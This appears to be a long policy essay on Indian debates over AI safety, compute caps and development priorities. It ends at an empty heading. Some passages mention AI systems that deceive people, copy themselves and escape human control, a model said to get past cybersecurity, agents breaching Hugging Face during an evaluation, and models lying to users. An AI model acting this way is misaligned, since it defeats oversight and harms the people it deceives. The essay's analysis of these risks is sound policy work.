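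The IndiaAI Mission has approved 13 projects on safe and trusted AI. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, counted eight in March. The other five came from a second call for proposals, which, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), attracted more than 400 applications. Ease My Prep names seven of the 13:

- Three detect deepfakes, one of them in live voice calls or recordings.
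- One tries to remove bias from medical AI.
- One develops ways of training models without pooling private data.
- One works on explainable AI for security.
- One studies machine unlearning, which makes a trained model lose particular information.

None of the seven named projects tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, break into a network or evade its overseers. Unlearning could in principle remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but the Guidelines mention it alongside bias mitigation and privacy. The government lists the themes of the whole set as bias, auditing, explanation, privacy and deepfakes. Ease My Prep adds risk assessment, so one of the six unnamed projects might touch on dangerous capabilities, but on this evidence they can't be more than a small part of the work. None of the named projects is mainly about Indian languages either, though these were prominent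 in the company pledges at the summit.

Timing explains some of this. The second call opened in December 2024, and the government had chosen the projects by October 2025, before the laboratory incidents of 2026. In October 2026, Shrivastava cited those incidents and Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos model as evidence of a dire need for regulation and guardrails. The next round of grants will show whether that concern changes what the Mission funds.

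The Indian government encounters dangerous AI capabilities mainly as a cybersecurity problem. On 3 July 2026 a senior official said that India was negotiating with the United States for access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing so that it could test the security of its critical digital infrastructure (IANS, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity*, 2026). This is a sensible response to a model that is good at finding software flaws, since defenders want to find them first, but it doesn't give India a way to check whether the model itself is under control.

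### ASTRA, an Indian catalogue of AI risks

Some researchers have defined the scope of AI safety more explicitly than the government has. In *ASTRA*, published in the month of the New Delhi summit, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) catalogue AI risks specific to India. Most of the researchers are at Ashoka University, and the non-profit EkStep Foundation supported the work.

They define an AI safety risk as a hazard that comes from a flaw in a system's design. Their rule of thumb is that a risk qualifies if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A biased loan model qualifies, and so does a program that lets users make malicious deepfakes, because better safeguards would have stopped them. An autonomous weapon that an army uses as intended does not qualify, because it is working as designed. Mass unemployment does not qualify either, because no software update would fix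 it.

Aggarwal and colleagues built the catalogue from academic work and news reports on AI harms, with particular attention to India's digital public goods, the shared systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme through which the state reaches hundreds of millions of people. They listed cases in five fields (lending, education, law, agriculture and healthcare) and excluded those that did not come from a design flaw. They grouped the rest by type and recorded when each risk arises, who causes it and whether the harm is intended. The first version concentrates on lending and education.

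*ASTRA* lists 37 classes of risk under two headings. "Social risks" covers bias and exclusion, toxic output, false output, security and privacy, and "situational awareness". In research on frontier AI, situational awareness usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. In *ASTRA* it means a system's failure to allow for poor infrastructure. One example is a face-recognition attendance system that can't send its data during an outage, so the education ministry's records show the school as closed.

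The second heading, "frontier and socio-structural risks", covers over-reliance on AI, concentration of power, job losses, environmental damage, opaque decisions and dangerous capabilities. Here too a term has changed meaning, since the summary table illustrates "frontier risks" with a credit-scoring model that rejects applicants without explanation.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that Western frameworks miss much of this. Their clearest example is caste. A credit model trained on the borrowing records of upper-caste city dwellers can reproduce old exclusions, and an auditor whose checklist omits caste will not look for them. Caste also affects privacy, because many Indians use initials to hide the caste that their full name would reveal. Aggarwal and colleagues also point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 65 earlier classifications into 1,612 risks, draws mostly on Western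 settings and commercial products. The European Union's AI Act, they add, depends on regulators and companies having far more resources than many Indian agencies have.

The criticism about caste is convincing. They also propose counting the failure to achieve public benefits as a risk in its own right, as when a farming tool helps large landowners and leaves smallholders out. That is a fair way to judge a welfare scheme, but it could also make any delay in deploying AI count as a safety problem.

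One of the 37 classes is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", and its example is a model that learns from published research how to design harmful biological compounds and then gives non-experts step-by-step instructions. But Aggarwal and colleagues exclude existential and catastrophic risks that "remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape", such as superintelligent systems escaping human oversight or an AI single-mindedly pursuing a badly specified goal.

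Their own definition would have covered these. A system that escapes oversight because its designers gave it the wrong goal has a design flaw, and a better version would fix it if someone could still install it. They exclude this case because they require evidence from Indian deployments, but they apply that requirement unevenly. Several entries, such as one about foreign hackers who slowly poison a lender's training data, read like invented scenarios. They also argue that because the probability of AI failures is often impossible to estimate, one must assess how severe the failures could be. Applied consistently, that argument would favour keeping a section on catastrophe.

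The exclusion is still defensible because an official auditing a loan app or a school tutoring program has little use for an entry on superintelligence. The same list excludes economy-wide job losses and "digital colonialism", which are not fringe concerns in India, and Aggarwal and colleagues say that all the excluded topics "merit serious inquiry". The paper is good evidence of what Indian researchers think auditors need now, but it gives little reason to think they regard extreme risk as fantasy.

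### What researchers say in public and in private

Other Indian specialists who have commented on the 2026 incidents mostly talk about the country's ability to test AI. Ayush reported that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told the India Mobile Congress in October that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The Hindustan Times column says that work on Indian benchmarks is under way but that their usefulness depends on the institution that can run them. It also argues that the military needs this testing soon, because officers considering AI for uses from payroll to targeting keep asking whether a given model suits India, and the company selling a system shouldn't be the only one to vet it.

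Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Shinde that frontier AI needs an independent regulator with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He describes himself as a testing specialist, so compulsory testing might well benefit his business. His proposal would still give India most of the powers that Ravindran's committee left out.

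Ravindran probably has more influence than any other academic over how India officially defines AI safety. The committee he chaired kept loss of control on its list of risks, but his working group also contributed to the summit declaration, which left it out. Both texts had to satisfy many other people, so they are better evidence of what he could get officials to accept than of what he believes.

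Public statements may also understate how worried people are. Two people who organised an informal gathering on AI safety during the New Delhi summit wrote afterwards that some panellists were far more candid about uncertainty and serious risk in private than on stage. In the sessions they attended, they heard a good deal about job losses, bias and who owns computing power, but nothing about AI gradually taking power away from people. This is a single account by newcomers to policy who saw only some of the hundreds of sessions, and they don't name the panellists or say how many were Indian. Between thirty and forty people came to the gathering, where one table debated whether AI development should pause. The organisers found that people working on AI safety in India often didn't know about one another.

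## The argument that extreme AI risk is India's concern too

Some Indian writers on security argue that extreme AI risk is a problem for India because frontier AI may cause harm that crosses borders. They say India would suffer that harm even though it did not build the systems responsible, and should therefore help set the limits on building them.

Most of the case appears in three texts. In his 2025 essay, Waslekar proposed an international agreement on AI. In January 2026, he and two colleagues at the Strategic Foresight Group, Ilmas Futehally and Jayantika Kutty, released a longer paper with NatStrat, mainly about India's national security. The third text is Ajay Kumar's Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), published on the eve of Mahatma Gandhi's birthday (ahimsa is Sanskrit for non-violence). Kumar is probably the civil servant of that name who was defence secretary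 from 2019 to 2022. If so, his alarm is useful evidence of what people who have run India's defence establishment think, though the column gives only his own view.

### Harm from systems that India did not build

Waslekar and his co-authors start with terrorism, which Indian security officials know well. They argue that terrorists, who have usually had to smuggle people and weapons into India, could use advanced AI to design a new pathogen or modify an existing one at a fraction of the former cost, and would no longer need to cross a border. They think India is especially exposed because its population is dense, its rural health services are limited and its borders are porous. An outbreak in Kashmir, the north-east or Delhi could overwhelm hospitals and set off a national panic.

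The point about borders is sound for a contagious disease, which spreads on its own, but weaker for chemical weapons, which someone would still have to make and bring to the victims. Design is also only the first stage of making a biological weapon, and they don't estimate how much AI would shorten the others. Still, this is the strongest part of their case because it gives a reason India might suffer more than the countries that build the models.

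Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) adds that AI could trigger a nuclear war if a decision-support system for nuclear weapons malfunctioned or was misused. Waslekar wrote in 2025 that no country had yet used AI for automated command of its arsenal, but that a race to use it in weapons governance would play out within three or four years. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, Pakistan and China, so an error in any of the three countries could draw India into a war, whoever supplied the software.

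The case for worrying about loss of control is more general. Waslekar and his co-authors say that if a superintelligent system escaped human control, India could do nothing about it afterwards, so only prevention would help. The idea has also reached MP-IDSA, the defence ministry's think tank. In a brief published there during the New Delhi summit, Vivek Chadha (2026), a retired colonel, described a future AI that teaches itself, preserves and copies itself, and deceives people in pursuit of what it takes to be its own interest. He also allowed that, ideally, such a system might make a better world than self-serving humans would.

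Kumar states the second step of the argument most directly: "Capability may be concentrated, but the consequences are universal." In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), a group of researchers outside India, make the stronger claim that poorer countries would suffer disproportionately. They describe six dangers: economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and AI that acts against human values. Some of this fits India closely, since they expect AI to threaten the IT and call-centre work that rich countries have outsourced.

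However, the claim of disproportionate harm is strongest for the non-extreme dangers. A country that depends on exporting services has more to lose from automation than one that buys them, but human extinction would be equally bad for everyone. An Indian official could accept most of the six dangers and still conclude that jobs should come first.

Some Indian commentators reply that humanity has always learned to manage its technologies, from fire to nuclear power. In response, Waslekar and his co-authors point to the wildfires that rich countries fail to contain, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and COVID-19. These are good evidence that capable states fail to prevent disasters, but humanity recovered from all of them, so the examples support taking precautions more than fearing extinction.

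### The agreement Waslekar proposes

Waslekar calls his proposal the "AI of Humanity Agreement". Its central part is the worldwide cap of 10^28 FLOP on training. It would also limit inference, or running a trained model, to 10^21. Experts would validate the figures and auditors would check compliance. The cap would initially last ten years, with a review every five.

Waslekar doesn't say whether his inference limit of 10^21 operations is a total or a rate, but he must mean a rate per second. A model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each word or part of a word it produces, so a total of 10^21 would run out after about five billion of them, or five or six for each of the 900 million customers he counts in India. A rate also matches Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose example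 limits are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference, exactly a tenth of Waslekar's figures. A computer running at 10^21 operations per second could train the largest model Waslekar would permit, which takes 10^28 operations, in about 116 days.

The other two parts offer developing countries something in return for accepting limits:

- The Global AI Accelerator (GAIA) would be an internationally governed laboratory with plenty of energy and money, working on advanced science, health, complexity and climate. Waslekar's model is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that India and six other members are building in France. They signed the ITER agreement in 2006 and the reactor is still not running, so a laboratory that moved at that speed would miss the whole ten-year term.
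- The Continental Capacity Creation Clusters (C4) would be three regional centres, in India, Brazil and South Africa, that train AI specialists from across the Global South. This is the least controversial part, and India could start on it without any agreement about the cap.

To get there, India would first assemble a core group with Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and then approach Washington and Beijing. Waslekar expected both to be more receptive than people assume, because neither wants a few companies to have too much power. Seven months later in New Delhi, the American delegation bluntly rejected global AI governance, which counts against his prediction.

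He calls the cap an inverse NPT because it would at first bind only a few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese, and not the countries that trail them. But the agreement would set the same limit for every country, so the comparison holds only while the leaders are near that limit and India is not.

### How long the cap would leave India alone

Waslekar argues that a cap so far above the roughly 10^23 FLOP of Indian models would not impede India. He says the country is more likely to run short of capital, energy, hardware and talent. But the scale of AI training grows exponentially, so the 100,000-fold margin could run out sooner than its size suggests.

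As of September 2025, the largest amount of training compute that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated for any model was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the cap. If the largest training runs grow fivefold every year, the leaders will reach 10^28 FLOP around the middle of 2027. India, growing at the same pace from 10^23, would reach it in about 2032. The first term of an agreement that began in 2026 would end in 2036, so the agreement would restrain India for the last few years of that term.

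So the cap would not impede India at first, but it would by the end of the ten years if India keeps pace with the frontier. Indian training runs would stay under the cap for the whole period only if they grew less than about 3.2-fold a year. Growth may well be that slow, but a country that wants to catch up should not plan for it.

The arithmetic does support the more modest claim that the cap would stop the leaders about five years before it stopped India. The frontier run of 2025 was about 5,000 times the size of an Indian one. Without a cap, that ratio would stay the same if both sides grew equally fast, but under the cap India could close the gap by 2032. This seems a better argument for the agreement than the one Waslekar makes.

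India's starting point is also uncertain, because it depends on how one counts training compute. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that when a small model is trained on a larger one's output, the training of both should count. That rule would matter a great deal in India. Waslekar and colleagues praise Fathom-R1-14B, a mathematical model from the Mumbai company Fractal, as a rare Indian success in scientific AI, but Fractal derived it from a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Fractal's own share of the training cost about $499, while DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

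Indian developers could also choose to train much larger models. In late 2025, the IndiaAI Mission offered them about 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. If all of these were as fast as Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second, and they trained a single model for four months at half their top speed, they would do about 2 × 10^26 operations. The real figure would be lower, since some of the chips are probably slower and many projects share them. But dividing the chips among small projects accounts for much of India's distance from the cap.

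| Starting point | Training scale (FLOP) | How far below the cap | Years to reach it at fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest published estimate, September 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 20 times | 1.9 |
| Indian models, on Waslekar's ratio | 10^23 | 100,000 times | 7.2 |
| Indian model that inherits DeepSeek-R1's training | 4 × 10^24 | 2,500 times | 4.9 |
| All 38,000 GPUs on one model for four months | 2 × 10^26 | 50 times | 2.4 |

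The figures for frontier and Indian models are both more than a year old. If the same trend continued, the largest training run of September 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of the cap. Companies disclose little about the scale of their training, and Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some models.

The date an agreement took effect could matter more than any of these numbers. Once a company had trained a model above 10^28 FLOP, a cap would stop others from matching it but let the company keep its model, unless the agreement also required it to give the model up. The NPT similarly recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. If the leading companies cross the threshold in 2027, an agreement signed afterwards without that requirement would protect their lead in the same way.

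### Whether computing power measures danger

A cap on computing power makes sense only if dangerous systems need a lot of it. Waslekar's examples suggest that some do not. The system that designed the toxic compounds, a drug-design program called MegaSyn, predates GPT-4, and a limit on the largest general-purpose models would not affect it. ORF's *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence* lists MegaSyn among the specialised biological tools that can help design medicines but might also help someone make a pathogen more infectious.

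The second example is DeepSeek-R1, which came up at a July 2025 panel held by Founding Fuel, a business media platform, and NatStrat. The published takeaways list the model, under Waslekar's remarks, as able to copy itself and get past cybersecurity. If that is right, a model trained on a 2,500th of his cap already has abilities that the cap is meant to prevent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 probably ran on models below the cap too, judging by the trend in training scale.

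Aguirre makes a narrower claim for such limits. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* that a cap on training combined with a limit on the rate of inference can probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. If he is right, Waslekar's cap addresses loss of control of the most advanced systems but does little about the AI-designed weapons that Waslekar's 2026 paper puts first.

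Waslekar's number is hard to defend. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and conclude that the limit should be low. Their draft agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of Waslekar's figure, and requires approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. They also point out that better algorithms and data make models of a given size more capable every year, so a fixed limit permits increasingly dangerous systems. That is a serious problem for a cap that governments would review only every five years.

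Under the American draft by Scher and colleagues, Indian models at 10^23 FLOP would already need approval, and they would reach the draft's ban in less than 18 months if their training compute grew fivefold a year. The draft would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and the United States and China would lead the agreement. Any limit low enough to be cautious would restrain India almost immediately. Waslekar's limit is high enough to leave India free, but it would also let the leaders in AI build models well beyond those of 2025, so he can't promise much safety.

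The January 2026 paper does not repeat the cap. Waslekar and his co-authors still criticise India's proposed digital law for having no compute thresholds, but their own scheme classifies AI by what it can do. Its "totally unacceptable" risk category covers systems that could undermine cybersecurity on a large scale, help users make chemical or biological weapons, manipulate large numbers of people, or deceive, copy themselves and escape control. The lower categories are systemic risks, such as human rights violations, and operational risks, such as deepfakes.

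Kumar also prefers to measure capability. He notes that the European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI by how people use it, and asks what happens when a customer-service system learns to find and correct an organisation's mistakes without being told to. He proposes thresholds like the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The more autonomous a system became, the more evidence of safety its developer would have to show before deploying it. Regulators would have standing authority to act when a new danger appeared, as aviation regulators do when they ground an aircraft type. He wants the IndiaAI Mission to fund the necessary work on testing, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and security, a considerable change from its current projects.

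Capability thresholds fit the danger better than a count of operations, but they are harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to test each model, which requires access to it and skills that India is only beginning to build. Computing power is easier to check from outside because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Kumar's rules would also apply at deployment, whereas the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation.

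### What leverage India has

Even if India has a strong interest in limits, it may have no power to bring them about. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, dispute this. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore could matter a good deal to the governance of catastrophic risk, and they give four reasons:

- Companies or governments might train highly capable AI on supercomputers or in data centres in these countries. India had four machines on the June 2023 list of the world's 500 fastest, the best of them in 75th place, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there over ten years.
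- Developers rely on people to rate a model's answers during training, and some of this work goes to countries in the Global South.
- Developers in these countries could adapt powerful open models and make them dangerous.
- Developing countries have often shaped international rules.

The first three depend on how companies build AI, which can change. Data centres give India the most direct influence, because its laws would apply to a model during training and not only after its release. Abungu and colleagues concede that American companies had so far preferred to train close to home, but see no technical need for it. They also assumed that India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips. In July 2025 Waslekar told the panel that the United States restricted chip exports to India because India would not discuss frontier risk, and that the United Arab Emirates escaped restrictions because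 G42, its main AI company, had published a safety framework. His explanation is doubtful, since the American rule that would have limited chip sales to India also covered the Emirates, and Washington had withdrawn it in May.

The fourth reason, that India can influence the rules, has held up best, although not in the way its proponents hoped. Abungu and colleagues show how arguments that developing countries adopted, such as the claim that cutting carbon emissions would hold back growth, changed international negotiations. They ask what would happen if those countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development. India's role at the Paris and New Delhi summits, where development received more emphasis and safety less, suggests that it does have influence. So far, that influence has probably reduced attention to extreme risk.

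Waslekar and his co-authors argue that India's 900 million customers allow it to demand safe products and refuse entry to any model that poses even a distant risk of escaping control or manipulating people on a large scale. They cite Brazil's order to Meta to stop training AI on its citizens' data and India's own 2023 licensing rule for imported laptops, after which Apple, Dell and Lenovo moved more assembly to India.

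These cases show that a large market can change how a company handles data or where it assembles its goods, but not that it can change what a company builds in its own laboratory. India also softened the laptop rule within months, after American officials lobbied against it. An import ban would not protect India from a terrorist who used the model elsewhere, or from a system that escaped during testing in California. It would work only as a threat, and only if the companies believed that India was willing to go without the best AI.

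There is little sign of that willingness. The skill at finding software flaws that drew India to Project Glasswing comes close to the paper's first "unacceptable" risk. The test for deception would be even harder to apply, since Scher and colleagues report that current models already lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. A strict reading of the test would shut most leading models out of India.

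The proposal for national security impact reports is easier to defend. Every advanced model, Indian or imported, would need an official assessment of the dangers it poses to the country. Waslekar also wants the National Security Council to follow new developments in AI hour by hour. India could do this without anyone's permission, and doing so would at least give Indian diplomats their own evidence for negotiations.

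### What should follow from the danger

Some people accept the first two steps of the argument but not the third. At the July 2025 panel, Srikanth Velamakanni, the chief executive of Fractal, put the chance of artificial general intelligence within three years at 20 per cent for the sake of argument, and later at 50 to 60 per cent within five. He said that if an asteroid had a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, people would start planning now. But he wanted India to plan its own attempt to build artificial general intelligence, at a cost of perhaps $40 billion. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in that conclusion. It also follows from a fear that whoever builds such a system first will dominate everyone else, which is different from a fear of losing control of it.

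Pankaj Saran, the convenor of NatStrat, doubted that limits on AI could work. He asked who would enforce a treaty when the rules-based order had almost collapsed, and cited nuclear agreements that have never come into force. One of them, the nuclear test ban treaty, is stalled partly because India will not sign it. He thought India should build first because "the world respects only your capabilities". Waslekar, by contrast, said India was refusing even to acknowledge the risk and that others would write the rules without it, as they had with the NPT.

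Saran's position on rules had softened by January 2026. In his foreword to the Strategic Foresight Group paper, he warned that terrorists might misuse AI to make weapons and that scientists feared some future models would be difficult to control. In NatStrat's *India's AI Moment*, he argued that India has the standing and the responsibility to press for responsible behaviour because it supplies talent, data and customers. He asked for sober assessment instead of alarm. He did not endorse a treaty or a cap in either text.

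The paper's launch on 15 January 2026 drew an audience that Waslekar's essay had lacked. Alok Joshi, the chairman of the National Security Advisory Board, launched it before military officers, officials from the government's scientific office and retired ambassadors. The hosts thought it was probably the first time that senior policymakers in India had discussed the security risks of AI that acts autonomously. But according to Waslekar's own group, Joshi closed the meeting by holding up the space programme as an example of cheap and responsible innovation. V. K. Saraswat, a member of NITI Aayog, came closer to the subject when he said that keeping a human in the loop was both an ethical and a strategic issue, but he was talking about weapons. Their presence shows that officials will listen to the argument, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree.

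Press coverage of the event differed in emphasis. StratNews Global's *Paper Flags AI’s Emerging National Security Risks* reported the warnings about pathogens and self-replicating systems in some detail. In The Federal's *To tackle AI for strategic autonomy, India should stop working in silos*, a columnist called the recommendations "a bit of a letdown". He did not discuss loss of control, but argued that India needed better universities, less sectarian politics, and chip factories under its own control, because an American president could cut off chips made in India by an American company.

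## The argument that development should come before extreme risk

Indian writers who oppose limits on frontier AI usually argue that India has more urgent problems, and that AI could ease some of them if it reached the people who need it. Few of them call the danger imaginary. Their argument is partly right, but many who make it are defending the use of AI against proposals that would slow only the building of more powerful models.

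### What "development first" can mean

Someone who says development comes first may mean that extreme risk is improbable, that it is real but the countries and companies building frontier AI should deal with it, or that attention to it uses up diplomatic time and money that poor countries need to gain access to AI. Each claim leads to a different policy. For example, someone who thinks extreme risk is improbable can ignore it, but someone who wants the Americans and Chinese to deal with it should welcome their proposals to slow down.

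Indian writers seem to rarely claim that extreme risk is improbable. Prasannarajan (2026) comes closest in *Alarmist Intelligence*, a column for Open magazine, where he dismisses as alarmism the idea that AI might end the human race within a decade. He also complains that a few company chiefs have made themselves the arbiters of what machines may do, but that is an objection to their power and has little bearing on the odds of a catastrophe.

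Sridharan, a corporate adviser, makes a more careful argument in The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Sridharan replies that nobody has an empirical method for calculating such a number. He still wants powerful systems tested before deployment, since the case for this precaution doesn't depend on accepting the prediction. That seems right, because an estimate made without a good method could be too low as easily as too high.

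The claim that others should deal with the risk is easier to find. The electronics ministry implies it when it says India has no reason to pause because it is not at the frontier. In CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India says that the builders of the most powerful models have largely shaped the debate about a slowdown. She thinks the more relevant question for India and much of the Global South is how to use AI in farming, education and public services. She doesn't dispute the danger, but she implies more than argues that the builders should deal with it.

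It is reasonable to hold the builders of AI models responsible, because they know the most about their models and can change them. But this does not mean India can stay out of the matter. India has long argued that rich countries should cut emissions first, but it has done so as a participant in climate negotiations.

The claim about time and money is usually implied by what writers choose to emphasize, but The Goan's *India AI Impact Summit and rise of development-first AI* (2026), a column from the week of the New Delhi summit, states it openly. For large developing economies, the columnist writes, "harm is the opportunity cost of underdevelopment". On this view, the most dangerous AI is the kind that people cannot get because it costs too much or works in too few languages.

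Sandeep Kumar Shukla, the director of the International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad, doubts that an AI slowdown is possible, but he does not put development ahead of extreme risk. He accepts that AI could make cyberattacks easier and help individuals develop harmful pathogens. In Mint's *US-China rivalry threatens global AI safeguards* (2026), he expects no country to slow down alone and thinks a global agreement could take decades. He still wants international inspection of frontier systems and stronger rules on military AI.

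### The case for spreading AI first

Singh and colleagues, in Carnegie India's essays of April 2026, make the fullest case for reaching the "last mile", their term for the people whom new technology usually reaches last. In one essay, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh say that many AI projects in the Global South succeed as trials but never grow. They hope the Global AI Impact Commons, the summit's collection of working examples, will help. It records the money, staff and technology each project needed so that other countries can copy it. Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms, is now being tested in African countries that share India's common-law tradition.

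Mittal and Singh recommend balancing the development of frontier models with the use of AI. An official could fully accept this recommendation and still support tests for dangerous capabilities. Mittal and Singh also want the Commons to include projects that failed or harmed their users, which is a modest kind of safety work.

Konark Bhandari's essay in the same collection begins with a warning from other Carnegie scholars that India is among the countries that may suffer AI's harms while gaining few of its benefits, and may face adversaries who use frontier AI against them. Bhandari uses the warning to argue that India needs leverage over the supply of computing hardware, but the warning would support concern about extreme risk equally well.

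Ravi Venkatesan, founder of the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian policy institute, told CNA that for most workers "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". India imports its frontier AI, so restraint at home would not stop foreign companies from selling to Indian customers, and informal and small businesses would lose the most. He wants AI to help these businesses find customers, qualify for loans and deal with regulations. He would reach them through self-help groups, farmers' organisations and local accountants, because he doubts that apps alone would be enough.

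*The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) cites a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States. These figures make the worry about diffusion look exaggerated. But Pew's survey found that many Indian adults had never heard of AI, so the report presumably describes people with office jobs, while Venkatesan is talking about everyone else.

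The World Bank's World Development Report for 2026 also supports him. According to The Indian Express' *The AI challenge*, the report finds that generative AI could automate only 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries to a high degree, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich ones. The gap is much smaller for jobs that could become meaningfully more productive, at 16.2 and 18.7 per cent respectively. Poorer countries would therefore get most of the benefit with less disruption, if they have the electricity, internet connections, skills and local-language data to use the tools. India's software exporters are an exception, as discussed below.

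MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a January 2026 feature that gives its author's views and not the institute's, turns the argument into advice for negotiators. It warns that strict binding rules would hold back innovation in the Global South and preserve rich countries' lead. It calls for unequal obligations, with lighter ones for AI in development work, such as care for neglected diseases and advice to farmers, and continued scrutiny of high-risk uses such as surveillance. It also warns that rich countries could use "responsible AI" as a cover for withholding technology.

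Even so, the feature concludes that international consensus on AI safety and risk becomes more critical as competition intensifies. It advises negotiating about safety on better terms rather than leaving the subject to others.

The earlier form of the argument did not address extreme risk. *AI for All, Beyond the Global North* (Sharma and Ramann, 2023), written for Carnegie India less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, discussed monopolies, disinformation, the misuse of generative AI and biased systems, but did not mention catastrophe or the summit. It suggested that India could design its own way of governing AI for countries with little computing power, whose people are poorly represented in models from the Global North. Sharma and Ramann saw a chance to make this case at a meeting India was about to chair of the Global Partnership on AI, where only four of the 29 members came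 from the Global South. By 2026 Carnegie India's scholars had to say where extreme risk ranked, because India had signed two statements about it.

### Whether attention to risk has crowded out development

There is little sign that work on extreme risk has taken money from development in India. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that the IndiaAI Mission had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million GPU hours by July 2026. Extreme risk is at most a small part of the Mission's safety programme.

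A government that wanted to protect spending on clinics and schools would worry about the cost of competing with the leading AI companies long before it worried about the cost of safety research. The government's Economic Survey warned in 2026 that trying to close the gap with the leading models could be prohibitively costly, Business Standard reported. The Mission's budget is about $1.2 billion over five years. The Indian Express' *If India wants to play ‘landlord’ in AI ecosystem* compares this with projected training and running costs in 2026 of $45.8 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic.

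The New Delhi summit provides a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe takes diplomatic time away from widening access to AI. Its declaration left catastrophe out, so if such talk had been crowding out access, developing countries should have gained a good deal. The most direct result on access was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework that 25 countries and organisations endorsed. The summit also brought announcements of more than $200 billion in investment, but two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them, so foreign governments conceded very little.

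Four months later, on 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with American export controls. The United States had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but this did not help India. Washington lifted the controls in less than three weeks. One summit is limited evidence, but it suggests that the main obstacle to access is the interests of those who control the models and chips, and that diplomats could discuss catastrophic risk without making access harder.

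### Redefining existential risk

Singh and Vale dispute the usual definition of existential risk, which covers events that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Their *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* is an entry in the AI Lexicon, a project of the AI Now Institute in the United States. They argue that a disaster's effect depends on the people it strikes as well as on the hazard. A poor society with weak institutions may not survive a shock that a rich one absorbs, and several smaller shocks can add up to the same result.

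By that reasoning, hunger, climate change or exclusion from the world economy can be existential for some societies though humanity as a whole would survive. Singh and Vale give military, economic and environmental examples:

- Armies have used autonomous weapons, mostly designed in rich countries, in places such as Libya.
- Chatbots threaten call-centre jobs in the Philippines, where workers have little social protection.
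- AI increases mining and electronic waste, much of which ends up in poorer countries.

They claim that these present risks match those of superintelligence in size and moral significance, and that far-off apocalypses distract from them.

The entry by Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale is weak evidence of opinion in India because its argument concerns the Global South in general. It does cite Chinmayi Arun, an Indian legal scholar, and a news report on electronic waste in Seelampur, a part of Delhi. Singh and Vale were doctoral candidates when they wrote it, apparently in 2021, Singh in Edinburgh and Vale at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The entry does not give their nationalities.

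Indian writers on AI policy are more likely to share the concern about exclusion from AI than to define it as an existential risk. The columnist in The Goan calls inaccessible AI the most dangerous kind but not an existential risk. Aggarwal and colleagues pay much attention to exclusion in *ASTRA* but use "existential" in its ordinary sense. Nidhi Singh and Venkatesan argue about priorities without redefining the term. Sridharan sees a greater danger in people gradually handing their decisions to machines, which would happen in rich countries too.

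The emphasis on exposure is valuable, and it supports the arguments of some of the people Singh and Vale criticise. Waslekar and his co-authors reasoned the same way about India's exposure to an AI-designed disease. An official who accepts the redefinition should therefore worry more about such a disease.

The claim that unemployment is as large a harm as extinction is much weaker. If India's call centres closed, many families would suffer badly, but the country could retrain people, tax whoever had gained, and recover, which would be impossible after extinction. Redefining "existential" this way makes the most sense for a small society that one disaster could end, such as a low-lying island state. For a country of 1.4 billion people, calling unemployment existential mostly makes it harder to discuss the few dangers that could kill everyone.

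### Slowing development and slowing adoption

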